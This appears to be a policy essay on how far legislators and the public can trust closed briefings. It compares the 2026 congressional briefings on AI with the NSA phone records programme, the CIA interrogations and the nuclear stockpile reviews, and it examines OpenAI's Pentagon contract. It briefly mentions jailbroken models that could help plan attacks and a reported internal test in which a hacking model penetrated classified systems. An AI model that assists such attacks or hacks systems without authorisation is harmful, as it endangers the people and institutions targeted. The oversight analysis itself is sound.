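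A member who can't win a vote can still speak, because the Speech or Debate Clause of the Constitution protects members from prosecution or lawsuits over what they say in the course of legislative business. Senator Mike Gravel relied on it in 1971, when he read from the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, at a subcommittee meeting. The Supreme Court held the next year that the clause protected the reading but not his arrangement with a private publisher. A member's colleagues can still remove her from the committee or, with a two-thirds vote, expel her from the chamber, and she might then lose access to the programme that worried her.

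She could also object without giving details. In December 2004 Senator Jay Rockefeller told the Senate that he opposed an expensive classified programme in that year's intelligence bill but didn't say what it was. Newspapers soon reported that it was a spy satellite. Outsiders learned that he objected, but even a careful hint can prompt people to look for the secret.

The United Kingdom gives its overseers a more regular way to report publicly. Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee examines secret material and publishes reports with asterisks where text has been redacted. The prime minister receives each report first and can remove material that would harm the agencies' work, but the report must then include a statement that material was removed. But ministers can withhold some information from the committee, and the prime minister can delay publication. The committee sent its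 report on Russia to Boris Johnson in October 2019, and it was published the following July, after a general election. American committees also publish reports on secret subjects, but no equivalent rule requires them to report after a closed briefing.

### The AI briefings of 2026

Most of the known closed sessions between AI companies and legislators in spring 2026 were with the House Homeland Security Committee. This isn't one of the committees that the president must keep "fully and currently informed", and the companies seem to have come voluntarily.

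Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, met privately with members of the House Homeland Security Committee from both parties on 18 March. Nine days earlier, Anthropic had sued the government because the Pentagon had labelled it a "supply chain risk". The company said the label followed its refusal to drop safeguards that blocked domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, while the administration cited procurement and national security. Thomas (2026) wrote on Newsmax that the members discussed the dispute only briefly. According to Briefly's *Anthropic meets with House Homeland Security behind closed doors*, which quotes Axios, they spent more time on export controls and on distillation, a way of copying a powerful model's abilities into a smaller one. Sources called the tone "friendly". An outsider could infer that the committee was interested in Anthropic's views on China, but could learn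 almost nothing about whether the Pentagon would respect limits on the use of AI, which was the main disagreement between Anthropic and the government.

On 23 April, OpenAI and Anthropic gave separate classified briefings to the committee's staff about models that are good at finding and exploiting software flaws. In Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* (2026), an aide afterwards called the sessions "proactive engagement", Anthropic called its briefing part of "ongoing engagement", and the chairman, Andrew Garbarino, praised "productive partnerships between industry and government". None of them said that the models were safe or that the staff had seen test results.

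Members said much more after a different session that week, which showed them how jailbroken models (ones whose safeguards somebody has defeated) could help plan a school shooting or a bombing. August Pfluger, a Texas Republican, called it "very scary". The company briefings were for staff, who rarely speak for themselves, and the material was classified, so the lack of alarm afterwards doesn't show that those briefings were more reassuring.

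Then, on 13 May, Anthropic gave committee members a live demonstration of Mythos, its most capable hacking model at the time. A demonstration is better evidence than slides, at least of what a model can do. But CyberScoop's *Closed briefing sets stage for House hearing on Anthropic’s Mythos* reported that the committee's top Democrat and the senior members from both parties on its cybersecurity subcommittee missed it. Committee Democrats were also asking for a classified session, which suggests they thought there was more to hear.

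Two attendees described the meeting anonymously. One, a committee aide, said it showed how urgently federal agencies needed access to such models. The other called it "productive" and said safeguards had come up (Government Executive, *House Homeland panel gets a rare look at advanced AI tool*, 2026). Neither account describes what the members learned about the safeguards. The aide's conclusion was about the model's usefulness, and a committee that wants agencies to have the technology may not look very hard for reasons to refuse it.

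In May Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, confirmed that Rudd, by then head of the NSA, had briefed him and the committee's chairman on Mythos, but he gave no details. At a hearing on 11 June, Warner argued for compulsory testing of models before release and said Rudd had told him privately that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours. Warner was describing an internal test, according to Straight Arrow News' *No, the NSA wasn’t hacked by AI. Here’s what actually happened*, but after The Economist repeated the remark, some readers thought that somebody had hacked the NSA. The Economist's writer, Shashank Joshi, said that he should have added caveats and that the result surely depended on other tools and very particular conditions. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Mythos AI Cracked 'Almost All' US Classified Systems in Hours* noted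 that no agency had publicly confirmed the claim or said which systems were involved.

The public learned far more from Warner's remark than from the statements after the other briefings, and the remark is evidence that a senior official was worried. But outsiders cannot tell how many systems the testers tried, what access they started with, or whether Rudd was exaggerating to make a point. When an overseer repeats one sentence from a briefing, the public can learn of a problem without learning how big it is.

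The closed sessions reported since October have been mostly about Nvidia and espionage. On 9 November, intelligence chiefs briefed the Gang of Eight, mainly about Iran but also about a woman close to Huang whom American intelligence suspected of working for China. Beijing denies the allegation. The White Rabbit Report's *The White Rabbit Digest (No. 13)* (2026), a newsletter summarising CNN's reporting, said that the FBI had first warned some lawmakers about her about a year earlier. The case shows that legislators can know about a serious concern long before the public does, although it has nothing to do with how a model behaves.

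Members of Congress were still asking the White House for information about AI in October. Early that month, Democrats were pressing it over its secret testing framework (Gold, 2026, *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*). Later in the month, two senior House Democrats, Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia, requested a closed briefing on the president's use of chatbots. In their letter, quoted in FedScoop's *Trump’s AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo*, they wrote that if faulty AI advice had led to the deaths of schoolchildren in a military strike, "we have a right to know that too". The briefing would inform their committees but not necessarily anyone else.

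A public report by the GAO that October was more informative than any of these sessions. The GAO surveyed officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, including tools that identify targets. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reported that six of the ten said their teams had identified risks in using the projects in operations, and that three didn't know whether anyone would keep monitoring the systems after deployment. The sample is small and the answers are self-reported. Still, outsiders can use these figures, and the GAO published them without naming a vulnerability that an enemy could exploit.

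### The case for meeting in private

The best argument for closed oversight is that people say more in private. A spokesperson for the Homeland Security Committee said it moved its meetings with technology executives behind closed doors "to allow for more substantive discussions". That is plausible if the committee wants to help fix faults, as in the cheap-talk model. But legislators can ask some hard questions in public. After a public hearing in 2025, Representative Seth Moulton asked Clark in writing which international norms on the military use of AI should be non-negotiable, and Congress published the reply in *Questions for the Record* (Clark, 2025).

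Closed sessions can also cover operational detail that a public hearing could not. Rudd could tell Warner how Mythos performed against real classified systems, but the NSA could hardly publish a list of the systems that failed. An intelligence committee can compare a company's account with what the agencies report, which is why Himes wanted his committee in the room with Huang.

Legislators can act on what they hear in a closed briefing. Congress can compel testimony, cut a budget or ban a use, while a journalist with the same information could only publish it and an auditor could usually only report it. This is a strong reason to give committees access, but it is a reason to trust the outcome only if the committee has seen enough to know when to use those powers. The known briefings of 2026 give outsiders little reason to think that committees have seen enough.

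### Deeks's double black box

Deeks, whose term "secrecy surrogates" covers committees like these, calls the use of AI inside classified government a "double black box" because the public can't see how officials make national security decisions, and the officials often can't see how the system reached its recommendation.

Deeks describes the consequences in *Losing public law values*, the Miller Center's excerpt from her 2025 book. A government lawyer can ask a human planner why he chose a target, but she will struggle to find out which factors produced a model's output, or whether a contractor trained the model on unlawfully collected data. Engineers gain influence over legal questions because their design choices determine which outcomes the system tends to produce. When something goes wrong, it is hard to tell whether the agency, the contractor or the operator was at fault. Legislators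 may not know that an AI tool was involved, and so may not know which incidents to investigate.

Deeks also describes a case, not involving AI, in which intelligence officials misunderstood how an NSA surveillance tool worked and then misdescribed it to the court that supervises such surveillance. A private attestation can therefore be sincere and still be false. Penalties for lying won't prevent such errors, which become more likely as systems get harder to understand.

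Her main remedy, set out in Just Security, is a framework statute for high-risk national security AI, modelled on the covert action law. Presumably, a senior official would have to approve each high-risk use in writing and the committees would hear about it in advance. If Congress can't agree on such a statute, she wants it at least to require regular reports, as it already does for war powers and foreign intelligence surveillance. She also suggests a joint committee on AI with permanent expert staff. The reports would make the committees less dependent on invitations, and the staff would help them understand what they received.

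*Peering into the 'Double Black Box' of National Security and AI* (Patel, 2025) is a review of Deeks's book by Faiza Patel of the Brennan Center, a legal institute that campaigns on civil liberties. Patel objects that the covert action and war powers laws assume separate, identifiable actions, whereas a battlefield system might run all day and produce thousands of recommendations. Congress would have to decide which of them to hear about, and members might lack the expertise to judge them. These are good reasons to base the duty to inform Congress on events instead, such as the adoption of a new system, a change to the limits on its use or a serious failure. An annual count of such events would also be fairly easy to publish.

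Congress's lack of motivation is harder to fix with legislation. Deeks herself worries that Congress may have little interest in oversight because both parties see AI as the key to competing with China. The May demonstration fits her concern, since one attendee told CyberScoop that members of both parties concentrated on preserving America's advantage.

Patel also doubts that technology companies, another of Deeks's proposed checks, will restrain agencies they want as customers. Anthropic's refusal in 2026 is a counterexample, at least by the company's own account. But Anthropic lost the Pentagon's goodwill by refusing, which may have discouraged other companies from doing the same.

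Even if all of Deeks's proposals for Congress became law, they would mostly inform legislators rather than the public. Deeks separately asks the executive to explain publicly why and how it uses AI in national security, but Patel isn't optimistic that the agencies will say much. Patel prefers specific publication requirements. Congress has already required officials to review the surveillance court's important opinions for declassification, and the redacted versions have let outsiders judge whether agencies followed the rules. Patel suggests similar treatment for the inventories of high-impact AI systems that a 2024 presidential memorandum told agencies to compile.

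Congress may soon have a version of the specialised committee, because Democrats won both chambers in November 2026 and take control in January. Solender and Curi reported that Hakeem Jeffries, the party's leader in the House, was creating a select committee on AI. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, treated the plan as less settled and noted that some of the party's future committee chairs opposed it because it would take power from their own committees. In the Senate, Chris Van Hollen, who had backed a joint committee, lost the leadership election to Chuck Schumer, who hasn't said whether he supports the idea.

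## Have closed assurances to legislators proved reliable before?

Members of Congress have relied for decades on agencies' own accounts of secret programmes. For a few, enough documents are now public to show what overseers heard, whether it was accurate, whether they could object, and what outsiders eventually learned. Three cases are especially well documented: the NSA's collection of phone records, the CIA's interrogation of prisoners, and the yearly assessment of US nuclear weapons.

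### The phone records

From late 2001 the NSA collected records of Americans' phone calls in bulk, including the numbers, date and length of each call but not what anyone said. At first the agency relied on the president's authority alone. In May 2006 the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which meets in secret and normally hears only from the government, approved the programme under Section 215 of the Patriot Act. That section let the FBI obtain business records relevant to an investigation. Its text was public, but few readers would have guessed that it was being used to collect records of nearly everybody's calls.

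The fullest account is the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's *Report on the Telephone Records Program* (2014). The Board is an independent five-member agency and had access to the classified files. Under the court's rules, analysts could search the database only for numbers that the NSA had reasonable grounds to link to terrorism. A search could cover everyone in contact with that number, their contacts, and their contacts' contacts.

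Section 215 had an expiry date, so Congress had to vote on it in 2010 and again in 2011. Before the first vote, the Department of Justice (2009) sent the House Intelligence Committee a five-page classified paper on the programme and agreed that every member of Congress could read it. The Department of Justice (2011) provided an updated paper under the same conditions. Members had to read it in a secure room, for a limited time, with committee staff present, and leave their notes behind as usual. Officials would be nearby at set times to answer questions, but among aides, only cleared staff from the leadership and the intelligence and judiciary committees could see the paper.

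Both intelligence committees offered the 2009 paper to all members of their chambers. In 2011 the Senate committee did so again, but the House committee did not. A representative first elected in November 2010 therefore voted on a four-year extension without being offered even the five-page paper.

The Department of Justice was fairly candid in the paper about the programme's scale, writing that the court's orders covered "substantially all" of the calls the companies handled, including calls within the United States. But the paper gave no legal analysis, so members couldn't learn how a law about relevant records had come to cover everyone's records. It also left out how far a single search could reach. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board points out that one search would generally let analysts see the full calling records of thousands of numbers.

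The paper's account of rule-breaking was much less candid. It told members of "technical compliance problems and human implementation errors", none of them in bad faith. The board also found no significant intentional misuse. But in March 2009 Judge Reggie Walton of the surveillance court had described how, every day since the programme came under the court's supervision, the NSA had checked the phone records against an alert list that included thousands of numbers it had never approved for searching. The agency explained that it had thought the restrictions applied only to archived data, which Walton said "strains credulity". In a separate incident, 31 analysts had searched the database over five days without realising it. Walton concluded that the NSA's systems "were never adequately designed to comply" with the rules. The intelligence committees had received the details, according to the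 department, but other members had only the milder version.

The court had depended on the NSA too. It learned of the alert list because the government reported it, after officials had described the system to the court inaccurately for more than two years. For about six months after that, Walton made the NSA get the court's approval for every number it wanted to search. An overseer working in secret had used real power to fix a problem, though it detected the problem late. But Walton let the collection continue, partly because the government had repeatedly told him that it was vital to national security.

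The board later checked that claim by reviewing the classified files on 12 cases in which, according to intelligence officials, the phone records had "contributed to a success story". It found none in which the programme had made a concrete difference to an investigation of a threat to the United States. In one case the programme had arguably helped to identify an unknown suspect, who had sent money to a foreign terrorist group, but the FBI might have found him anyway. According to the 2011 paper for members, no other tool, or combination of tools, could "provide an equivalent capability". The programme was faster and reached further back than a subpoena, so that might have been true, but the board saw little evidence that the extra speed and reach had produced results.

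According to Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board testimony to Congress, the board was unanimous on ten of its twelve recommendations, but two members rejected the majority's view that the programme was illegal and should end.

### Wyden's warning and Clapper's answer

Senator Ron Wyden, a Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, knew about the programme and objected to it. In a speech on 26 May 2011, which his office published as *Wyden Says Official Interpretations of Patriot Act Must be Made Public* (2011), he said it was almost as if there were "two Patriot Acts", and that many members of Congress hadn't read the one that mattered. He said Americans would be "stunned" and angry when they found out. He and Senator Mark Udall had proposed an amendment requiring the attorney general to publish the government's reading of the law without describing any particular programme. The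 Senate blocked the amendment, as the Federation of American Scientists reported, and the committee's chair promised a hearing instead. Congress passed the extension the same day.

The two senators tried again in a March 2012 letter to the attorney general. According to Common Dreams (2012), they also warned that a secret operation under Section 215 was less crucial to security than officials maintained. So more than a year before any leak, an attentive outsider could have known that two well-placed senators thought the government was stretching the law and exaggerating the benefits. The oversight board's majority later agreed with them on both points. In terms of the earlier calculation, Wyden detected the problem, was willing to object, and made sure outsiders could hear him. But he couldn't say what the problem was, and most people had no way to tell a serious warning from an ordinary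 political complaint.

At an open hearing in March 2013, Wyden asked James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, whether the NSA collected "any type of data at all on millions or hundreds of millions of Americans". CBS News' *Intel chief apologizes for "erroneous" answer on NSA data* reports that Clapper answered "No" and then, when pressed, "Not wittingly." In *Wyden Statement Responding to Director Clapper’s Statements About Collection on Americans*, Wyden (2013) said he had sent Clapper's office the question a day in advance and had offered a chance to amend the answer afterwards.

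The intelligence committee's members had the information to know the answer was wrong, but secrecy rules prevented them from saying so. In a letter to the committee's chair on 21 June 2013, Clapper (2013) called his response "clearly erroneous". He said he had been thinking about the content of communications and hadn't thought of Section 215. He added that his staff had admitted the error to Wyden's staff soon after the hearing, and that he could correct it openly only now that the programme was no longer secret. This account is hard to reconcile with a television interview earlier that month, in which he had called his answer to the committee the "least untruthful" one he could give. But even if the mistake was honest, the private correction went to people who already knew the truth and left the public with a false statement for three months.

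The correction came only because Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, had leaked documents about the programme to The Guardian in June. Within days, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *DNI Statement on the Collection of Intelligence Pursuant to Section 702* (2013) claimed that the activities reported in the press rested on authorities "fully debated and authorized by Congress". Government lawyers similarly argued in court that Congress had adopted the secret reading of Section 215 by renewing it. The oversight board rejected this argument. Most members of Congress had been forbidden to read the court's orders, and the court did not write an opinion explaining its reading until August 2013, seven years after it first approved the programme. If the argument had succeeded, the meaning of a public law would have changed on the basis of a five-page paper kept in a locked room.

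In January 2014 the board recommended ending the programme, but a year later EFF, a digital rights group, still listed the recommendation as "Not implemented". In May 2015 a federal appeals court held that Section 215 did not authorise the programme (Second Circuit, 2015). The court didn't order the collection to stop, because Congress was already debating the law (Congressional Research Service, *The Potential Impact of the Second Circuit's Ruling Against Bulk Collection*). The USA FREEDOM Act of June 2015 ended bulk collection. The phone companies kept the records, and the NSA could request them with court approval. The classified programme had run for nearly twelve years before the leak, and Congress changed it within two years of the public finding out.

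### The CIA's interrogations

In 2002 the CIA began using harsh methods, including waterboarding (simulated drowning), on prisoners suspected of terrorism. The Senate Intelligence Committee later spent several years comparing the agency's statements about the programme with more than six million pages of its records. The committee released a redacted summary of about 500 pages in December 2014, but the full study is still secret.

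The study found that the CIA first briefed the committee's chairman and vice chairman on the methods in September 2002, after interrogators had already used them. The CIA did not brief the other members until 6 September 2006, the day President Bush publicly acknowledged the programme. During those four years, a statement that "the committee has been briefed" would have been true only of its two leaders.

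Even those briefings are hard to reconstruct. In 2009 the CIA gave Bob Graham, who had chaired the committee in 2002, four dates on which it believed it had briefed him. Graham, who was known for writing down nearly everything he did, checked his notebooks and said that no briefing had taken place on three of those dates. He reported that the agency agreed. A legislator without such detailed notes might have been unable to prove that the dates were wrong.

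The briefings also contained errors, according to the study. In April 2007 the CIA's director, Michael Hayden, told the committee that interrogators had never punched or kicked detainees, though the agency's own reviews of a prisoner's death described rough physical treatment. The CIA said it had held fewer than 100 people, but the committee counted at least 119, of whom at least 26 did not meet the agency's own standard for detention. The study also examined 20 of the agency's most prominent claims that the methods had foiled plots or led to the capture of terrorists, and judged every one wrong in some fundamental respect.

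Some legislators did object. Jane Harman, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, wrote to the CIA in February 2003, questioning the policy and urging the agency not to destroy videotapes of the interrogations. The agency destroyed them in 2005, and outsiders didn't see her letter until 2008. Senator John McCain told the CIA that waterboarding and sleep deprivation were torture. Yet a Justice Department legal opinion of July 2007 relied on the agency's account that no member briefed on the programme had called for it to stop or thought the methods inappropriate. The agency had used the supposed lack of objections in closed briefings as evidence that the programme was acceptable, and the public could not check whether anyone had objected.

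The CIA disputed much of this. In its written reply, it admitted poor management and some inaccurate statements but denied any systematic effort to mislead. It maintained that prisoners subjected to the methods had provided valuable intelligence, but conceded that nobody could know whether other methods would have obtained it. Six Republican members of the committee went further in a dissent. They argued that the CIA had generally tried to keep Congress informed, that the methods had produced important intelligence, and that the majority had reached wrong conclusions partly because it interviewed no one involved. The majority replied that a criminal investigation had made interviews impractical and that it had used transcripts of earlier interviews.

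The criticism about interviews is fair, because documents can't always show what somebody meant or said aloud. It is most relevant to whether officials intended to mislead and how useful the methods were, the points on which the two sides disagree most. It is much less relevant to the wrong number of prisoners or the four years in which most of the committee heard nothing. For an outsider in 2005, the assurance would have been unreliable whether or not the errors were deliberate.

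### The yearly nuclear assessment

The United States has not carried out a nuclear test explosion since September 1992, so it has to judge without one whether its ageing warheads still work. President Clinton started a yearly review in 1995, and Congress wrote it into law in 2002. The procedure for these classified assessments is public.

The directors of the three nuclear weapons laboratories (Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia) each write an assessment of the weapons their laboratory is responsible for, and must state whether the country needs an underground test to resolve any problem. The commander of US Strategic Command, whose forces would use the weapons, writes a separate assessment. Each laboratory must also keep internal "red teams" of experts who challenge its conclusions and examine any independent evaluations by the other laboratories.

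These reports go to the secretaries of energy and defence by 1 December. The secretaries can add comments, but the law requires them to pass the originals to the president unaltered by 1 February. The president then has until 15 March to send everything to Congress. If he misses that deadline, the directors and the commander have to brief the defence committees themselves by the end of March.

Outsiders don't see the letters, but officials regularly say in public whether the assessments have called for a return to testing, and so far none has. Outsiders also hear from JASON, a group of mostly academic scientists with security clearances who advise the government. In 2006 JASON reviewed the laboratories' research on how plutonium ages and published an unclassified summary, which concluded that most types of warhead core should last at least 100 years. In 2009 it reported that refurbishment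 could keep the existing warheads in service for decades with no expected loss of confidence. The laboratory directors then told a Republican congressman, in letters that became public, that JASON's summary had understated the difficulties. In 2019 JASON said that research on plutonium ageing had not received enough priority and urged the government to resume making cores as soon as possible.

An outsider following these exchanges couldn't check a warhead, but she could see that qualified people with access disagreed, roughly what they disagreed about, and that neither side thought the country needed to test. In 2012, a National Academies of Sciences committee that also included experts with clearances concluded that the country could maintain a reliable stockpile without test explosions if it paid for the necessary work. Many scientists and arms control experts have found this conclusion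 convincing.

Not everyone has accepted the nuclear laboratory directors' assurances that weapons can be maintained without explosive tests. Doubts about this were among the reasons the Senate rejected a treaty banning nuclear tests in 1999. Robert O'Brien, a former national security adviser to President Trump, argued in Foreign Affairs in 2024 that the United States should test new weapons in the real world and not rely only on computer models. In October 2025 Trump said he had ordered testing to resume, but his energy secretary explained a few days later that the planned tests would not involve nuclear explosions. Some critics on the other side of the debate suspect that the laboratories exaggerate ageing problems to win larger budgets. Both groups can point to real gaps in what the public knows, but they generally don't claim that officials hide the directors' conclusions from Congress.

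### Why one arrangement is easier to believe

| | Phone records | CIA interrogations | Nuclear stockpile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival experts with access | No outside body with comparable access until the oversight board's review in 2013 | The CIA's own inspector general, then the Senate study | Other laboratories, red teams, Strategic Command and JASON |
| Signed personal judgement | Sworn declarations to the court | Testimony by CIA directors | A letter from each director and the commander, passed on unaltered |
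| Physical record | Logs of searches | Cables, and videotapes that the CIA destroyed | More than 1,000 past test explosions, and weapons taken apart every year |
| Public output while secret | Almost none | Almost none | Unclassified JASON summaries and officials' statements |

A signature by itself seems to provide little assurance. The surveillance court had sworn declarations from NSA officials and still received a wrong account of the alert list. A laboratory director's letter is more convincing because the director is an expert on the subject, has to answer a specific question, and knows that people at a rival institution can prove him wrong if he makes a mistake.

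Physical records are also useful only if someone examines them. The NSA had logs of its analysts' searches all along, and when it audited three months of them in February 2009, it quickly found 14 improper searches by three analysts. The CIA's cables were available for years before the Senate committee's staff reviewed them. In the nuclear case, people examine the evidence every year, whether or not anyone suspects a problem.

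Rival experts probably matter most, because they make the other safeguards work. The phone records programme looked very different once five people with clearances, a staff and no stake in it examined what it had achieved. Their review took about seven months and didn't depend on any new discovery, so a similar body could have done the same work in 2009 and reported to Congress before either vote.

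But nuclear warheads are also easier to assess reliably. The laboratories usually gain money and work when they report a problem, so they have less reason than most organisations to hide one. The NSA and the CIA wanted their programmes to continue, as an AI company selling to a defence ministry would. Warheads also change slowly and have decades of test data behind them, while a company may replace an AI model within months.

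The nuclear assessment is also about whether a device works, which is closest to the claim that a model behaves as intended. The phone records and interrogation cases were mainly about whether an agency was obeying the law and keeping to agreed limits, and the closed assurances in both cases were unreliable on those points. The surveillance promises in OpenAI's Pentagon contract are of this second kind. An AI equivalent of JASON might check error rates well, but it would need access to records of use before it could say much about surveillance.

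### The cases nobody hears about

The phone records and interrogation cases are famous because they went wrong, so they may not show how reliable closed assurances are in general. When a closed briefing is accurate, or a committee quietly stops a bad plan, there is usually nothing to leak.

If programmes that misled their overseers are more likely to become public than honest ones, the known cases could greatly overstate the failure rate. Suppose that agencies run 100 secret programmes and mislead their overseers about ten. If half of those ten become public, along with one in 30 of the honest programmes, the public will know of eight programmes, five of which involved misleading briefings. The failure rate among known cases would be 63%, when the true rate was 10%. These figures are invented, but nobody has reliable ones, because compiling them would require access to the programmes that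 stayed secret.

In a 2011 speech, Wyden listed four secret activities that had ended in scandal: the CIA's spying on Americans, the NSA's reading of telegrams, the Iran-Contra affair and the warrantless wiretapping that followed the attacks of September 2001. He concluded that secret interpretations of the law "will not stay secret forever". His examples are weak support for that conclusion, because he could hardly have listed an activity that was still secret.

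At least one apparent success has become public. Time magazine reported in 2004 that the White House had scaled back a secret plan to help favoured candidates in Iraq's elections after Nancy Pelosi, then the Democratic leader in the House, objected to it privately. If the report is right, a closed briefing worked as intended, and the public learned of it only through a leak.

Failures can also stay hidden. The telegram programme ran for about 30 years before Congress exposed it, and outsiders might still not know about the phone-records collection if Snowden had not disclosed it. The bias could therefore run in either direction, though successes are probably under-reported more than failures. The nuclear assessment is less subject to this bias because it happens every year and was not chosen for any scandal. But without test explosions, outsiders can't be certain that its long record without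 known failures means the assessments were correct.

Because something was wrong in each of the scandals, they are more useful for estimating how often overseers would visibly object to a problem. An outsider needs that estimate to decide how much to trust silence. In the phone records case, two senators objected publicly but couldn't say what they were objecting to. In the interrogation case, the early objections stayed secret for years. These are only two cases, and those that came out may differ from those that didn't. Still, they suggest that v, the chance that an outsider hears a meaningful objection, can be very low even when overseers know enough to object.

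A better estimate would require checking closed assurances without waiting for a scandal. Congress could have an inspector general draw a random sample of classified briefings each year, compare them with the agencies' records, and publish only the number that contained serious errors. Outsiders would learn a good deal from that number about how far to trust the next briefing, and it would be hard to argue that publishing it helped an enemy.

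## What happened when OpenAI asked the public to trust a classified deployment?

OpenAI reached its agreement with the Pentagon just after one of its main rivals had refused the Pentagon's terms. OpenAI published some of the clauses the next day, and a news organisation later obtained more through a lawsuit. Outsiders could therefore start comparing the official account with the text almost immediately, whereas they had waited years to do so for the phone records programme.

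### The break with Anthropic

In July 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI for prototype AI tools. The blogger thezvi, in *A Tale of Three Contracts*, wrote that a special version of Anthropic's Claude was the only language model successfully deployed on classified networks. He also wrote that Anthropic's contract explicitly prohibited domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons that kill without a human decision. He relied on public and private sources and hadn't seen the contract's text.

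In early 2026 the Pentagon insisted on being free to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic wanted to keep its two exceptions. Anthropic said publicly that the department had threatened to label it a "supply chain risk", which would shut it out of defence work, and to invoke the Defense Production Act, which can compel companies to supply the government. It called these threats contradictory because one treated Claude as a danger and the other treated it as essential.

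The Pentagon made what it called its "best and final" offer and set a deadline of Friday 27 February, according to Nolan (2026), in *The Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO a ‘liar’ with a ‘God complex’*. The day before the deadline, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company "cannot in good conscience accede", though O'Brien (2026) reported that it wasn't walking away from the talks. The offer included some of Anthropic's own proposed language on surveillance and weapons, a person familiar with the talks told Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s* (2026). Anthropic objected that the department could still set the limits aside when it thought this necessary. So the two sides disagreed partly about who would decide when a limit applied, and a list of red lines doesn't show readers who decides.

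That Friday, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced the supply chain label. Hours later, Altman announced that OpenAI had a deal.

### What OpenAI published

The next day OpenAI published a long post with three red lines and two paragraphs of contract text. The company said it signed mainly because the armed forces needed strong AI models as potential adversaries adopted them, and because it wanted to calm the conflict between the government and the AI industry. It had asked the Pentagon to offer every AI company the same terms, and it opposed the label on Anthropic.

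OpenAI also claimed that its agreement had more guardrails than any earlier agreement for classified deployment, including Anthropic's. Outsiders couldn't check this because neither contract was public. According to thezvi, Anthropic's deployment already had a model trained to refuse some requests, software that monitored its use, and company engineers working alongside the government, much the same safeguards OpenAI was advertising.

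The red lines are flat prohibitions, but the contract language that OpenAI published to support them has conditions attached.

| Red line | Published wording, 28 February | How the wording is narrower |
|---|---|---|
| No mass domestic surveillance | No "unconstrained monitoring of U.S. persons' private information" | It allows monitoring under some constraint, and may not cover data that anyone can buy |
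| No directing of autonomous weapons | No independent direction of them "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control" | It applies only where existing rules already require a human |
| No high-stakes automated decisions | No taking over of decisions that "require approval by a human decisionmaker" | It has the same condition |

The paragraph on weapons opens with the permission for "all lawful purposes". A State Department official also described the contract as permitting "all lawful use", according to University of Minnesota Law School's *Prof. Alan Rozenshtein Interviewed by The Atlantic About Pentagon’s Deal With OpenAI* (2026). The Pentagon's own policy does not ban autonomous weapons. It calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", as Bloomberg Government noted.

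The Pentagon can also rewrite its own policies. OpenAI answered that the contract refers to the laws and policies "as they exist today", so later changes wouldn't loosen the limits. *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?* (2026), a legal analysis from March, disputes this. It argues from 150 years of Supreme Court decisions that "lawful purposes" means whatever is lawful when the customer uses the product, not when the parties signed. The published text supports OpenAI only a little. It gives a date, January 2023, for one Pentagon directive, but in a sentence about testing weapons systems, and the years in names like "National Security Act of 1947" are just part of the names. Another clause could explicitly freeze the rules, but OpenAI hasn't published one.

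A more immediate problem with the surveillance wording was purchased data. Data brokers sell records of people's movements, web browsing and finances, which AI can combine into a detailed picture of somebody's life. Fortune (2026) reported that legal and policy experts saw a possible gap in the wording for such data. When somebody asked online whether the Pentagon could analyse it in bulk, Katrina Mulligan, OpenAI's head of national security, replied that the Pentagon "has no legal authority to do this". The Intercept pointed to evidence that she was wrong, including a declassified 2022 government report and the Defense Intelligence Agency's warrantless purchases of Americans' location data, which the agency's lawyers had approved. If the government considers bulk analysis of purchased data lawful, a contract for "all lawful purposes" could permit it.

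### The amendment of 2 March

Altman went back to Emil Michael, the Pentagon official responsible for research and engineering, and on Monday 2 March he announced new language saying that the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals". A second sentence says that the department understands this to prohibit deliberate tracking, surveillance or monitoring, including with "commercially acquired" personal information. Axios reported that the parties had agreed on the language but hadn't yet formally signed it.

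The new wording was a real improvement on paper. It closed much of the data-broker gap, and because it omits "mass", it seems to cover surveillance of a single person as well as of millions. The new weak points are "intentionally" and "deliberately". American agencies that target foreigners also collect a great deal of information about Americans, which they call incidental collection and consider legal. The Intercept compared the new wording to Clapper's "Not wittingly", and a former Pentagon official who had worked on military AI told its reporter that "intentional" was a "get out of jail free card".

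Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army, doubted that the Pentagon would count it as "surveillance" if a model compiled dossiers on private citizens from government and commercial databases. Carson co-founded Public First, a political fundraising group that supports AI safety regulation and gets part of its money from Anthropic, a disclosure The Intercept added to its article about a week later. The Intercept has its own conflict of interest because it has been suing OpenAI over copyright since 2024, as its articles disclose. These interests matter little to the criticism of the wording, since anyone can read the published clause and see that it leaves "surveillance" undefined, but they matter more when Carson gives his opinion about text that nobody outside has seen.

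OpenAI's announcement also said the Pentagon had "affirmed" that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use the service without a new agreement. Carson said he didn't believe this exclusion was in the contract, because it would keep the tools out of urgent intelligence work such as analysis for the war with Iran. The contract language OpenAI published on 2 March doesn't include the exclusion, so outsiders can't tell whether it is a binding term or a spoken promise. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor who used to work in the Justice Department's national security division, said a real exclusion would be in the contract and not in a tweet.

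Tech Policy Press asked which forms of mass domestic surveillance OpenAI thinks the law already permits, a question the amendment didn't fully settle. OpenAI had said that the Pentagon considered the practice illegal and had no plans for it. But the Pentagon had just broken with Anthropic, partly over a contractual ban on it. Officials might have resisted the ban because, as they said at the time, they didn't want a supplier enforcing it, or because they thought some mass surveillance was lawful. The published clauses are compatible with both explanations.

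### The refusal to release the contract

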